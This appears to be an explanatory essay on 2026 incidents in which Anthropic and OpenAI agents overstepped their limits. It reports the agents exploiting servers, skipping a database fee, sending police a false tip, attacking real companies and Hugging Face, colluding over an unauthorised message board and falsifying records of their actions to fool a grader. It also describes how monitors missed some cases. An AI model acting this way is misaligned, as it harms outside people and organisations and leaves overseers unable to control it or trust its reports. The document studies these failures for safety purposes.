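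Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts two cases. In one, a model couldn't reach an online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in a university's server. In the other, a model working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

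Both tasks were harmless, and the models were pursuing the goals they had been given, but they didn't stop when they should have. An agent that gives up at the first error message won't cope with unfamiliar work. Training probably rewards getting past obstacles, because in most training environments they are part of the task to be solved. On a real website, however, the owner may have put an obstacle there to keep people out.

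Anthropic said that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It presented these cases as examples, so there may be more. The company is changing its training and has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

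### The police tip

The best-known case doesn't fit the pattern of persistence very well. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

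Nothing had blocked the model from sending an invented tip to murder investigators. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. That seems the most likely explanation. But any list of prohibited actions will have gaps, and an agent that understood the reasons for these prohibitions would have known not to send the tip.

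Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The harm was therefore small, but the model did nothing to limit it. Anthropic discovered the tip only on September 28 and told the police in early October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

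### Exercises on the real internet

The more serious cases came from cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from these tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

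Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

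In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. To investigate further, its researchers reran the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw.

Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue, which suggests that it had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Making the environment look more real had little effect on Mythos 5, which acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Being in the middle of the task had apparently biased the model's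 reading of the evidence.

The reruns also made the internal research model look worse. It had stopped its attack in the real incident but continued it in most of the reruns.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of very hard security exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and began to look for solutions on other organisations' systems.

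METR, an AI evaluation group, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. OpenAI reports that some refused to take part, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

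Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers they were supposed to submit, but they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's grader didn't make that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Impossible tasks are also a hazard in training, because an agent can earn a reward on them only by cheating.

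### Mistake, eagerness or learned habit

The day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in Fortune (2026) that the models had stuck to their assignment but found an aggressive, unintended way to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair description if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than the model having malicious goals of its own. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

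The later reports suggest that the agents did not simply stick to their assignment. METR found that some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own task and began gathering access and information for the others. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

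OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. If so, the agents need not have been malicious. They would have transferred a useful skill to a new setting, as advocates of broad training hope, but used it where they weren't supposed to.

A simple mistake probably explains the police tip, and it may explain much of what Opus 4.7 did. Over-eagerness better explains the behaviour of Mythos 5, which carried on even when it had better information. The Hugging Face agents seem to have learned a habit of trying to satisfy graders, since they reasoned about the grader at length and kept going when they already had the answers. A habit learned in training could also make an agent over-eager, so these last two explanations are compatible.

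The incidents also differ in how much the models tried to hide. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence in its four cases, and no goals beyond the assigned task. At least 20% of the Hugging Face agents that METR studied were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. The agents that explained why said they wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. That is less alarming than a plot against their developers, but falsified records would also mislead any human who relied on them.

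### Whether reinforcement learning was the cause

OpenAI provides the most direct evidence about training. During one reinforcement learning run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly tried to probe their environment beyond its intended limits. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the attack. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more common during such a run. But a model might probe more simply because it is becoming more capable, and METR's investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour.

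Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct made it less common. The two companies measured different behaviours in different models, so their findings don't conflict.

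As with the mathematical discoveries, only a comparison with a version of the model trained without reinforcement learning could show whether that training was responsible for the model's behaviour. The controlled experiments on reward hacking come closer to such a comparison, but their environments are much simpler.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

Anthropic found its first three security incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. That is a rate of about 0.002%, but btw.media points out that the runs involved different models, exercises and configurations, and didn't all offer the same opportunity to cause harm.

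A test by the UK AI Security Institute produced a rate about 10,000 times higher. The institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%, and it applies only to that model in that exercise.

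System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, also contain very different rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the rate were 0.01% and responses were independent, about 10% of tasks with 1,000 responses would still include at least one such action. In coding tests that started the model off with prewritten text, the model acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

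Earlier system cards had recorded milder versions of the behaviour in the security incidents. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but later found reasons to do it. But Anthropic had never tested its models in a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means. Nothing in its pre-release tests suggested misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

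Anthropic has since built a test of this kind. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took similar actions in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to say what they would do on the real internet. In an OpenAI test based on ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software as safeguards could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

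Such incidents are also hard to detect. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other cases as severe. But one kind of monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of its material, and one agent's summary did not make clear that the action it described was malicious.

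The public may not learn of an incident even when the company knows about it. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can therefore appear to have worse-behaved models than one that does neither.
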